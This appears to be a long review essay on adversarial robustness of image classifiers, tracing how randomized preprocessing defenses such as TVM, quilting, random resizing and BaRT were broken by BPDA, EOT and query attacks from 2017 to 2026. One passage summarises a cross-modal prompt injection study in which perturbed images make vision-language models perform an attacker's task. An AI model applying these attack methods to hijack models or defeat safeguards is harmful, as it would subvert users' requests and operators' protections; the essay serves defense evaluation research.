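The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack has improved a good deal since 2018. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defenses by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. As of April 2026, its best adversarially trained network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), and 93.68% of clean images. The original network of Mądry and colleagues now scores 44.04%, three points below the 2018 measurement, so eight years of better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy only slightly.

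Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by training on 300 million synthetic images. They doubt that more data and computing power alone will go much further. Their projections level off near 90%, and even reaching that would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use. In a small test, people also scored only about 90% on the images that AutoAttack produced against the record network, because some of the altered images no longer looked like their original label. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from a flaw in the AutoAttack test.

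Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and the robust ones were 7.6 points less accurate on average. For 30 ImageNet networks, the average loss was 8.5 points. Under attack, these ImageNet networks averaged 46.7% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half that of the 2018 attack on random resizing. The 2017 defenses scored zero under attack on the same dataset.

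The leaderboard also has a recent example of the 2018 problem. MeanSparse adds an operation, after training, to the network that held the record. The result scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, apparently a new record. An attack that used BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the added operation.

### Whose claims the attack tested

The attack on random resizing and padding tested what Xie and colleagues had claimed. They said that random transformations could defend against white-box attackers, and Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker exactly the knowledge that "white-box" implies. The only other limit in the 2017 experiments was on computation. Athalye and colleagues reject such limits, arguing that a defense is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

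Guo and colleagues assumed a gray-box attacker who was unaware of the defense, so the 0% accuracy does not contradict any number in their tables. They acknowledged that this assumption favored their defenses in the comparison with ensemble adversarial training, and they left attacks designed to get around their transformations to future work.

But they claimed much more than they had measured. One of their stated aims was a defense that stays effective when the attacker has information about it. They wrote that a complex, random transformation without a gradient would be difficult to attack "even when the adversary knows both" the network and the transformation. They had also criticized other defenses under Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a defense to hold up even when the attacker knows how it works. The 2018 attack assumed an attacker with this knowledge and eliminated the protection.

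Athalye and colleagues write that Guo and colleagues "do not succeed in white-box attacks" and attribute this to the attacker's ignorance of the random draw. The sentence they quote in support describes results from gray-box attacks, and none of the 2017 experiments included TVM or quilting in the attack. More accurately, Guo and colleagues predicted that white-box attacks would be difficult but did not test this.

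According to a footnote in the 2018 paper, Guo and colleagues suggested in private correspondence that quilting may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how it works. The attack uses those details because it runs the real defense forward at every step, which for quilting requires the database of clean patches. Athalye and colleagues did not test an attacker without that database.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, sets two conditions for relying on such a secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A random draw made afresh for each image meets both. A secret patch database is easy enough to replace, since the defender can sample another million patches from ImageNet, although a network trained on images quilted from the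 old patches might then do worse. It is less clear whether queries would reveal anything useful, or whether the attacker would need the exact database at all, since ImageNet is public and an attacker could build a similar one.

A defense's general method is hard to keep secret, and Carlini and colleagues see no justification for testing only against attackers who are unaware of it. They call resistance to such attackers the bare minimum. They also say that an attack breaks a defense only if it stays within the conditions the defenders set. By that standard, the 2018 result breaks the defense of Xie and colleagues outright. It also refutes the argument that TVM and quilting would withstand an informed attacker. It does not invalidate their gray-box measurements, but those are of little use to anyone who expects a determined attacker.

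### The warning signs in the 2017 tables

Athalye and colleagues listed several symptoms of obfuscated gradients, and some were already visible in the 2017 results. One symptom is that a single-step attack does better than an iterative one. In the 21-pattern test that Xie and colleagues ran on Inception-v3, the single-step attack FGSM reduced accuracy far more than the iterative attacks Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool did.

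The comparison is not entirely fair because the attacks used perturbations of very different sizes. FGSM changed each pixel value by 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, while the other two looked for the smallest change that worked. For a typical photograph, the FGSM change has a normalized size of about 0.08. DeepFool needed only 0.0019 to fool an undefended GoogLeNet, although it would need more to succeed on 21 patterns at once. Even FGSM with a budget of 2, which left 41.2% accuracy, made changes about eight times as large as DeepFool's 0.0019. The difference in accuracy was therefore a reason to run an iterative attack with the same budget as FGSM. When Athalye and colleagues ran an iterative attack with a budget of 8, accuracy fell to zero.

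The results for TVM don't have this problem, because Guo and colleagues adjusted all four attacks to the same dissimilarity, and FGSM still did the most damage. This pattern can reveal a hidden gradient, but its absence doesn't rule one out. FGSM was the weakest attack against both cropping and quilting, even though quilting's true gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Another symptom is that attackers with less information do better than attackers with more. The adversarially trained network with random layers never fell below 86.1% accuracy under the 21-pattern attacks of Xie and colleagues, yet in the 2017 competition an attack whose designers did not know about the layers reduced it to 25.2%. The settings differ, since the competition allowed larger perturbations and the entry averaged its predictions. But the less informed attack left accuracy about 60 points lower, which suggests that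 the attacks in the paper were too weak.

Against the same adversarially trained network without the random layers, FGSM became less effective as the perturbation budget grew. Accuracy was 84.4% with a budget of 2, 87.4% with 5 and 90.2% with 10. Here the cause is the network's training, since training on single-step attacks can teach a network to mask its gradient around each image. The network is therefore a poor base for judging what the random layers add.

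Guo and colleagues saw quilting's nearly constant accuracy under stronger attacks as a strength. That result should also have prompted them to keep increasing the budget until the attack succeeded on every image. Neither team did this, and neither tried many random perturbations to see whether any worked where the gradient attacks had failed.

### Fixing the randomness first

For randomized defenses, Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking the defense with a single random draw held fixed. If the attack still fails, it has a problem unrelated to the randomness. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and watch how the success rate changes.

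In Xie and colleagues' own tests, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner succeeded on the resizing and padding patterns they had prepared for and failed only on new ones, so the attacks had to account for more random draws. Carlini and colleagues specifically warn against relying on a huge number of possible draws for security.

The same test would have given a different result on TVM and quilting. With a fixed set of dropped pixels, or with quilting at $K=1$, an attack that left out the transformation would still have failed on many images. This would have suggested that the missing gradient was the problem before randomness had to be considered.

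Under the 2019 guide, testers should also check that doubling the number of steps does not make an attack stronger. On ImageNet, attacks with full access to the network usually need 100 to 1,000 steps. Guo and colleagues used 10 for I-FGSM and 5 for DeepFool. The guide also recommends counting an image as safe only if it survives every attack. Scored this way, accuracy in Guo and colleagues' gray-box comparison would have been at most 30.51% for quilting, 31.37% for TVM and 41.06% for cropping, the results of the most damaging single attack on each.

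Carlini and colleagues say that an ineffective defense could pass all of these checks. Randomness also weakens one of the most useful checks, which is to see whether an attack without access to the gradient beats attacks that use it. Such attacks estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, and in 2019 the existing ones did poorly against randomized defenses.

A defense that withstands the 2018 attacks can still lose accuracy under stronger ones. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) tested several defenses that use a diffusion model to clean CIFAR-10 images. One of them, DiffPure, kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA with averaging over random draws, but only 51.25% under PGD with averaging and a better approximation of the cleaning step's gradient. The simplest version of the paper's own defense, also called TARO, kept 88.27% under that PGD attack, well above the adversarial training record.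 On a sample of 128 images, backpropagating through the entire cleaning process reduced its accuracy to 71.09%, while a version that also models adversarial perturbations explicitly kept 87.50%.

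## Attackers with less information, 2018 to 2026

The 2017 defenses looked best against attackers who did not know the network's weights or did not know that a defense altered the image before classification. Quilting defended against 80–90% of attacks in that setting, and random resizing and padding came second in the 2017 competition. Many real attackers lack this information because a company that runs a classifier online need not publish its weights or describe its preprocessing. The defenses could therefore be worth using even though a fully informed attacker defeats them.

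### Smooth perturbations

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, studied attackers who query the model. Chuan Guo had also led the 2017 work on TVM and quilting. The three noted that transformation defenses had so far shown no weakness to black-box attacks, but suspected that this was due more to the attacks than to the defenses. Existing attacks searched over all possible changes to an image and mostly produced fine, pixel-by-pixel noise, which JPEG compression and similar transformations remove.

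The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of waves, from low-frequency waves that change gradually across the whole picture to high-frequency waves that change from one pixel to the next. Guo, Frank and Weinberger restricted the attacker to the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves 2,352 values to choose instead of 150,528. A white-box Carlini-Wagner attack with this restriction still succeeded on every image, although the mean squared change was two and a half times as large as without it.

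They then applied the same limit to the boundary attack, which needs only the network's predicted label. This attack starts from random noise that the network already misclassifies and moves toward the original photograph in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label stays wrong. On an undefended ResNet-50, using low-frequency steps cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. With JPEG compression or 3-bit colors in front of the network, at the same settings as in 2017, the ordinary boundary attack made no progress. The low-frequency version reduced the mean squared change to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without using any information about the transformation.

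That is a root-mean-square change of 0.032, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale. For a typical photograph it corresponds to a normalized L2-dissimilarity of about 0.06, the strength that Guo and colleagues used for most of their comparisons in 2017. It is about six times the change that Athalye and colleagues needed with full access, so the missing information made the attack harder.

A small change can survive rounding to 3 bits, even though neighboring levels are 1/7, or about 0.14, apart. If an attacker brightens a whole region by 0.03, and the region's pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, about a fifth of them cross into the next level and jump by 0.14, so the region's average brightness still rises by 0.03. This averaging does not preserve fine noise, which raises one pixel and lowers the next.

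Guo, Frank and Weinberger did not test TVM or quilting, the two defenses the 2017 paper recommended. Both make random choices, which should slow a boundary attack, because a step can look successful under one random draw and fail under the next. It is easier to work out whether smooth perturbations would survive the smoothing, at least for TVM.

### Why TVM lets wide perturbations through

In the earlier five-pixel row, TVM flattened a one-pixel bump but left a change to three neighboring pixels in place. There is a general rule behind this. Take a row of pixels with a long flat background, which barely moves, and suppose the attacker raises $w$ neighboring pixels by $h$. Let $a$ be the height of the bump after smoothing. With the squared error, and with no dropped pixels, the defense minimizes

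$$w(a-h)^2 + 2\lambda a$$

The first term measures the disagreement with the incoming image. The second is the total variation, which counts the height of the bump twice. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$a = h - \frac{\lambda}{w}$$

and the bump disappears altogether if $h$ is no larger than $\lambda/w$. The edges cost the same however wide the bump is, while the disagreement from flattening it grows with every pixel. At $\lambda=0.03$, a one-pixel bump of 0.03 vanishes. A ten-pixel bump of the same height loses only 0.003 and keeps nine tenths of its height.

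Dropping pixels at random helps the defense a little. If only five of the ten raised pixels survive, the bump's height falls by 0.006. The released code smooths twice as strongly, which doubles the reduction to 0.012 but still leaves more than half of the bump. The same holds in two dimensions. A square block $w$ pixels wide has edges of total length $4w$ and an area of $w^2$, so its height falls by $2\lambda/w$ if total variation adds up the absolute differences between neighboring pixels.

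An attacker who knows nothing about TVM can get most of a perturbation through it by keeping the perturbation smooth. The attacker still has to find a smooth pattern that fools the network, which usually takes a somewhat larger perturbation. Quilting has no comparable formula, because its output depends on which patches are in the database.

### Low-frequency attacks on the competition's best defenses

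In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested smooth perturbations against random resizing and padding. They took the preprocessing step from each of the top four defenses in the 2017 competition and put it in front of the same network, the public Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training.

The attack was the momentum-based iterative method that had won the competition, with a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. To test whether low frequencies matter in themselves or whether any smaller search space would work as well, Sharma and colleagues also limited the attack to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of components each time. The low-frequency version always did better than the other three, so the size of the search space did not explain its advantage.

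In one test, the attacker had the weights of the adversarially trained network but did not know about the preprocessing, as in the gray-box setting of 2017. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. Against the noise remover that had won the competition, they succeeded as often as against the network with no preprocessing. In another test, the attacker built the images on different networks. None of the four preprocessing steps, including random resizing, gave the network much extra protection from low-frequency perturbations, and the adversarially trained network was roughly as vulnerable to them as an ordinary one.

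Resizing and padding probably does so little here because smooth patterns don't depend on exact pixel positions. In the one-pixel tests of Xie and colleagues, a small shift probably changed which positions the network kept. A pattern that alternates every pixel has the opposite sign one position over. In a wave that repeats every 32 pixels, neighboring values differ by at most a fifth of the wave's height, so it hardly matters which ones the network keeps.

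Smooth perturbations gave no advantage when both the attacker's network and the target were undefended. At a budget of 16, people can see the low-frequency patterns, although they still recognize the picture. Smooth perturbations also work badly on small images. When Sharma and colleagues cut the attack from all 32 frequencies in each direction to the lowest four, its success rate against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 54.6% to 26.5%.

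### Random resizing as part of an attack

Xie and colleagues themselves later used random resizing and padding in an attack. In their input-diversity attack, presented in 2019, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient on their own network, with the aim of fooling a different one. Changing the image's size and position from step to step makes the perturbation less likely to overfit the attacker's network.

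Input diversity is close to EOT with a single random draw per step, although EOT averages over the draws of a known defense and input diversity is meant to help with any unknown target. Because it also prepares the perturbation for a target that resizes and pads its inputs, an attacker who uses it is partly ready for the 2017 defense without knowing that the defense is there.

Input diversity was still in use in 2026. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used it in *MAPE* both to test defenses and to generate training images for their own defense. They shrank the images in Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, to 64 by 64 pixels, built adversarial images on one network and tested them on an undefended ResNet-34. The ResNet-34's accuracy was 1.0% under input diversity, 1.7% under the plain iterative attack and 17.6% under FGSM. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language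 Pre-Training Models* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also resizes images, to several scales, to attack models that match photographs with captions.

### TVM against transferred images

Liu, Xie and colleagues also tested TVM against attackers with different amounts of information. They combined it with adversarial training, as they did every defense in their comparison. The table gives the percentage of Mini-ImageNet images that the ResNet-34 classified correctly under a 50-step iterative attack with a budget of 8/255.

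| What the attacker has | No defense | Adversarial training | TVM with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.4 | 58.4 | 66.2 |
| A different network | 1.7 | 56.3 | 61.3 |
| A separately trained copy of the network and defense | 3.4 | 29.2 | 45.6 |
| Full knowledge, using BPDA and EOT | 0.0 | 15.4 | 4.5 |

Across four attacks and three source networks, TVM with adversarial training kept between 59% and 67% accuracy when the attacker had access only to an undefended network. Most of that accuracy came from adversarial training. Adding TVM raised accuracy by 3 to 7 points in these tests, compared with 8 points on clean images.

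TVM contributed more, 10 to 19 points, when the attacker had trained a copy of the whole system. This is the best recent evidence that TVM helps when the weights stay secret. But against fully informed attackers, the combination did worse than adversarial training alone, by 9 to 11 points under iterative attacks, so a defender who adds TVM is relying on the attacker not having full information.

### Vision-language models

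Much recent work on adversarial images concerns vision-language models, which describe a picture or answer questions about it. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) applied TVM to the input images of three of these models without retraining them. The attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the defense. The table shows the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs.

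| Budget | No defense | TVM |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| 2/255 | 36.3 | 67.3 |
| 4/255 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| 16/255 | 17.3 | 39.4 |
| 32/255 | 13.9 | 14.6 |

TVM also produced large gains at small budgets for the other two models. At 4/255, it raised accuracy on the same questions from 14.6% to 64.4% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 34.1% to 65.3% for InternVL3.5-4B. On clean images, it lowered the three models' accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.7 points on VQAv2 and on TextVQA, which asks about text in pictures, compared with about 10 points for a ResNet-50 in 2017.

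At 32/255 the protection was almost gone. This fits the formula for bumps, in which the height a bump loses doesn't depend on how tall it is. A budget of 32/255 allows a change of 0.125, and at $\lambda=0.03$ even a one-pixel bump of that height would keep three quarters of it. The attacker could therefore get past the defense by making perturbations larger, without making them smooth.

Chen, Ouyang and Wu also repeated, in effect, the one-pixel test of Xie and colleagues. The models they tested cut an image into square patches, which are 14 pixels wide in LLaVA. The researchers shifted adversarial images sideways, wrapping the edge around to the other side. Most shifts weakened the attacks considerably, but shifts of exactly one or two patch widths weakened them much less, because every pixel kept its position within a patch. The perturbations depended on how pixels lined up with the network's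 grid, as they had in 2017 with a very different type of network.

Their own defense combines mild smoothing with a random shift, rotation or change of scale, so it draws on both of the 2017 ideas. It kept 69.8% accuracy on the LLaVA test at 4/255 and 46.8% at 32/255. They also attacked it using gradients computed through the defense and averaged over random draws. This lowered accuracy on TextVQA, generally more so with more draws, but accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model.

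Results for random resizing and padding have been more mixed. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model would carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. They computed the perturbations on one model, with a budget of 16/255, and tried them on others. On MSCOCO photographs, the attack succeeded 90–96% of the time against four undefended models and 5–25% of the time with random resizing and padding. On ImageNet photographs, the defense reduced the success rate from 70–94% to 17–39%.

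Yang and colleagues still describe the protection as limited. That seems harsh for MSCOCO, especially as their attack already averages over scaled and rotated copies of the image, but it is fairer when random resizing is compared with other defenses. JPEG compression, which involves no randomness, held the attack to a lower success rate than random resizing in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. SmoothVLM, which combines the model's answers to many randomly masked copies of the image, kept the success rate below 5% on both MSCOCO and ImageNet. These rates measure how often the model did what the attacker wanted, so the user may not have got a correct answer even when the attack failed.

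### Attackers who can only send queries

Some query attacks use the network's confidence scores as well as its labels. The attacker compares the scores for two slightly different images to see which change brings the network closer to a mistake. A random defense interferes with this comparison because it makes new random choices for each query. Suppose a change lowers the correct label's lead by 0.02, and the defense adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the lead each time. The measured difference between two queries then has a standard deviation of about 0.071 and the right sign 61% of the time. If the attacker sends each image ten times and averages the answers, the standard deviation of the difference drops to 0.022 and the sign is right 81% of the time.

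In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) measured the effect of such averaging on several random defenses for a CIFAR-10 network. They did not test random resizing, and the most similar defense they tested adds slight random noise to every image. They ran 1,000 steps of the Square attack against it, which tries square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. The attack succeeded on 56.8% of images with one query per trial, 77.4% with five and 82.7% with ten. The average number of queries in a successful attack rose from 48 to 1,829.

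Repeating queries may not be the best use of them, though. In another test on the same network, the plain Square attack succeeded on 89.8% of images with a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack with ten queries per trial had the same limit and succeeded on 82.7%. The two tests used different samples of images, so the gap may not mean much, but it suggests that much of the gain from averaging came from sending more queries. The noise did make the Square attack slower and somewhat less successful. Without any defense, it succeeded on every image after an average of 115 queries.

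Defenses that add noise inside the network or to its output did a little better, with the attack succeeding 70–72% of the time at ten queries per trial. Dashtbani and colleagues propose multiplying the logits by a random factor, which distorts the confidence scores but never changes the predicted label. With the widest range of factors, this defense held the attack's success rate to 42.5%. They acknowledge that it has little effect on attacks that use only the label, such as the boundary attack. Random resizing can change the label, so it should disrupt those attacks as well.

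The competition version of random resizing averaged 30 predictions per image, so its scores would have only about a fifth as much noise. The defender would already have done averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, argue that an attacker facing any random defense can average away the randomness or send more queries, as long as the scores remain informative. They propose a deterministic defense that adjusts the reported probabilities so that the attacker's estimated gradient points in a misleading direction, without changing the top label.

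A fixed rule is also vulnerable, because an attacker can learn it. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked AAA, an earlier defense of this kind that reshapes the scores to trap the attacker in false low points of the loss. Their attack reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. It raised the success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, but successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115.

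## Stacking more transformations, 2017 to 2026

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues did not test the combination of cropping, TVM and quilting, expecting it to be little stronger than its best part. They relied on *Adversarial Example Defenses* (June 2017), in which He, Wei and colleagues broke all three defenses they attacked, each of which combined several weaker ones. Over the next eight years, other researchers combined more transformations, and more unusual ones, hoping for a different result.

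### Three combinations in 2017

Feature squeezing combines two transformations to detect adversarial images. It runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer color levels, and a median-filtered copy. If the class probabilities for any two versions differ by more than a threshold, the system flags the image. The transformations complement each other because reducing color levels removes small changes to many pixels, while the median filter removes large changes to a few.

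He and colleagues attacked it with the Carlini-Wagner optimizer, using gradients from the original and smoothed versions. Color reduction has no useful gradient, so they left it out of that step and checked each intermediate image against the full detector. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 size of the change it needed.

| Defense | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
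| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Color reduction (1 bit for MNIST, 3 bits for CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 by 2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, beating the combination took a smaller change than beating color reduction alone, although the combination should be at least as hard to beat. An image passes the detector only if all three versions get nearly the same probabilities, so an image that fools the network and passes the detector will almost always fool the network after color reduction too. The attack on color reduction alone probably missed smaller changes, so 0.945 overstates that defense's strength.

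The combination did make attacks on MNIST harder. He and colleagues describe an L2 change of 4.76 as very small, but over 784 pixels that is a typical change of 0.17 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which anyone could see. Most of the added difficulty came from reducing the digits to pure black and white.

Another defense combined one network trained on all ten digits with 20 specialist networks, each trained on some of the digits, in the hope that no image could fool them all in the same way. He and colleagues found images to which every relevant network gave the same wrong label, with changes 81% larger than those needed to fool a single network. They also combined three detectors designed independently by other researchers, and flagged an image as adversarial if any one detector did. To attack this combination, they treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class of the CIFAR-10 classifier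 and searched for images that avoided both the true class and the eleventh. The average change needed rose only from 0.11 to 0.18.

He and colleagues suggest that combining defenses adds little because an image that fools one detector often fools the others. In their tests this happened between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair of detectors, so it explains at most part of the result. The experiment is also weaker evidence about a stack of random transformations, because none of the three defenses made random choices.

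### Moving or dropping pixels, then repairing the image

Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, combined a random step with a denoising step. Their defense replaces 100 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, each with a random pixel from a small window around it. It picks mostly background pixels, because attacks spread their changes over the whole picture while the network relies mainly on the object. It then removes noise by using a wavelet transform to represent the image as a sum of patterns of different sizes and positions, and shrinking the faint ones.

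The Carlini-Wagner attack left an undefended ResNet-50 with 4.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. With the defense and a majority vote over ten random runs, accuracy was 98.0%. But the attacks did not take the defense into account, and even in this easy setting, adding JPEG compression to the stack lowered accuracy to 93.4%.

Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini then attacked the complete defense. Accuracy fell to 0%, and 97% of the images received the label the attackers had chosen.

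A later measurement helps explain why Pixel Deflection was such an easy target. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) compared how much nine preprocessing defenses alter an image, and Pixel Deflection altered it least. It scored 0.988 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, while TVM scored 0.876. The identity function is therefore a close substitute for Pixel Deflection when an attacker computes gradients. After 50 rounds of a BPDA attack, accuracy fell below 5% with either defense, and over 90% of targeted attacks succeeded. This is a second independent test of TVM, after the one from 2018.

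Like TVM, ME-Net drops random pixels and reconstructs the image, but it favors reconstructions that a few row and column patterns can produce rather than ones whose neighboring pixels have similar values. Tramèr and colleagues chose to study it because the ME-Net paper, unlike those on similar earlier defenses, tested its defense thoroughly and concluded that it was sound. Those tests included two attacks designed for ME-Net, but both were less effective than plain BPDA, so neither was well suited to the defense.

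The ME-Net paper also combined the defense with adversarial training. This version's accuracy fell from 50% to 32% when the attack averaged over random masks. The same network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust. Tramèr and colleagues think this happened because the attack that generated the training images did not average over the masks, so the network learned to resist perturbations that were far from the worst ones.

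### The Barrage of Random Transforms

In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) accepted that simple transformations fail individually and asked whether a large random collection would resist attacks. Their defense, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations in ten groups: color precision reduction, JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, changes to the image's frequencies, zooming, shifts in color space, histogram equalization (which spreads out the brightness values), conversion to gray, and denoising.

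For each image, BaRT draws several transformations, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order. The order affects the result. If noise comes before a reduction to eight color levels, the final picture has eight levels, and if it comes afterward, the picture has many more. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, counts the possible sequences of $k$ transformations from a pool of $n$ as

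$$\frac{n!}{(n-k)!}$$

There are about 12 trillion ways to choose and order ten of the 25 transformations, before counting their random settings. As with random resizing, the large number of possibilities is little evidence of security.

NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team's own account for a general audience, reports these accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

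| Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76 | 0.0 |
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65 | 36 |

The paper's main claim, a 24-fold improvement over previous work, compares 36% accuracy with 1.5%. The ratio overstates the gain because the comparison network had almost no accuracy left. Still, 36% on ImageNet under an attack that took the defense into account was far above anything that Guo and colleagues or Xie and colleagues could show. The defense lowered accuracy on clean images by 11 points. Targeted attacks never succeeded when the defense used ten transformations.

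The attack was serious for its time, combining BPDA with EOT and using up to 40 random draws. For BPDA, the team trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations. Each network received the image, its pixel coordinates and the transformation's random settings. The team first confirmed that it could defeat each transformation individually. All the attacks took almost a year of computing on a DGX, an NVIDIA multi-GPU server.

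The team counted the computation that attacks required as a strength of the defense, and compared the defense to cryptography, where a system only has to make attacks impractical. The comparison assumes that nobody will find a more efficient attack, which is a reasonable assumption for ciphers because outsiders have spent years trying to break them. The team did say that expecting perfection would be foolish and that it looked forward to new attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that the team also ran no tests with black-box attackers.

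### Better gradients against the barrage

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), at Berkeley, gave the most thorough reply in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They rebuilt BaRT because its designers could not release their code or the network's weights. They trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked it with a budget of 16/255. Every attack used 40 steps of PGD and averaged over random draws, and the attacks differed only in how they backpropagated through the transformations. They tested two versions of the defense, one with a nearly complete set of 26 transformations and one with only the 21 that are differentiable. The table gives accuracy in percent.

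| Gradient used by the attack | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained networks for most transformations, as in the original tests | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where one exists, trained networks elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1 |

The defense is the same in every row of the last column, so the range in its measured accuracy, from 26% to 65%, comes entirely from how the attack computed its gradient. Trained networks, the most elaborate method, gave a weaker attack than treating the transformations as if they did nothing.

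The five transformations without a usable gradient do not seem to have helped either, with accuracy at about 25% with them and 26% without them. An adversarially trained network kept 37.1% accuracy on the same dataset at the same budget, although it classified only 78.3% of clean images correctly. These results come from a rebuilt defense on ten classes, so they do not establish the true accuracy of the original defense on ImageNet, which was reported as 36%. They show that the original attack method can overstate accuracy by a factor of two.

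### Why a poor substitute makes a defense look strong

An attack with a bad gradient still uses its whole perturbation budget, but it pushes many pixels in directions that don't help the attack or that weaken it. The network then classifies more of the images correctly, and each one counts as a success for the defense.

NVIDIA's account justifies the trained networks by arguing that if a substitute's output is close to the transformation's, their gradients should be close as well. The staircase that follows a ramp is one counterexample, and a smooth function can fail in the same way. Suppose the transformation returns a pixel value $x$ unchanged and the trained network returns

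$$g(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(200x)$$

The network's output is never wrong by more than 0.01. Its slope, however, is $1 + 2\cos(200x)$, which swings between −1 and 3, while the true slope is 1 everywhere. The slope is negative across one third of the range, where the attacker would move the pixel the wrong way. Training compared only the networks' outputs, so nothing discouraged such ripples.

Sitawarin and colleagues offer several other explanations. In the trained networks, each output pixel depends only on input pixels at most 11 positions away, but cropping and enlarging a 224-pixel image can move a pixel much farther. The networks also learned from untransformed images, but during an attack they receive images that earlier transformations have altered. Errors also accumulate because the attacker backpropagates through several substitutes in a row. As a rough model, if every substitute kept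 80% of the gradient's alignment with the true direction and the errors were unrelated, ten of them would leave $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

The identity is also wrong for transformations that move pixels, but it adds no ripples, which may be why it did better.

### When averaging over random draws is too weak

Exact gradients do not fully solve the problem, because they still vary from one random draw to the next. To study this variation separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defense they could from a pool of 33 differentiable transformations. They used Bayesian optimization, an automated search, to choose how often and how strongly to apply each one. Each trial required training and attacking a network, so they shortened both steps during the search.

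They then compared three attacks on the finished defense. The baseline was PGD with EOT as Athalye and colleagues had used it. The budgets were 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 81.1 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5 | 61.1 |
| Baseline EOT | 70.8 | 33.8 |
| Their own attack | 6.3 | 29.9 |

Their attack differs from the baseline in three ways, starting with the loss. The baseline computes a cross-entropy loss for each random draw and averages the results. The gradient of that loss shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the correct label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 on one draw and 0.999 on another, the gradient with respect to that label's logit is about 500 times larger on the first draw. A few draws therefore dominate the average gradient, which changes a lot from step to step.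 Sitawarin and colleagues instead average the logits over the draws and maximize the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one.

The second change applies to ResNets, whose skip connections carry a layer's input forward past the layer. The attack halves the part of the gradient that comes through the layers instead of the skip connections, which makes the gradients from different draws agree more. The third change is an optimizer that keeps six running averages of past gradients, each with a different decay rate, so that noise from single steps tends to cancel.

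All three changes mattered. With the new optimizer but the old loss, accuracy fell only to 23%, and with the other two changes but no running averages it fell to 51%. Sitawarin and colleagues connect this to a standard result for smooth, convex problems, where the error after $T$ noisy gradient steps shrinks roughly like

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the gradient varies between draws. Attacking a neural network is not a convex problem, so the formula is only a guide, but it suggests that overcoming ten times as much noise takes about a hundred times as many steps. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy leveled off, and they advise other testers to use at least a few thousand.

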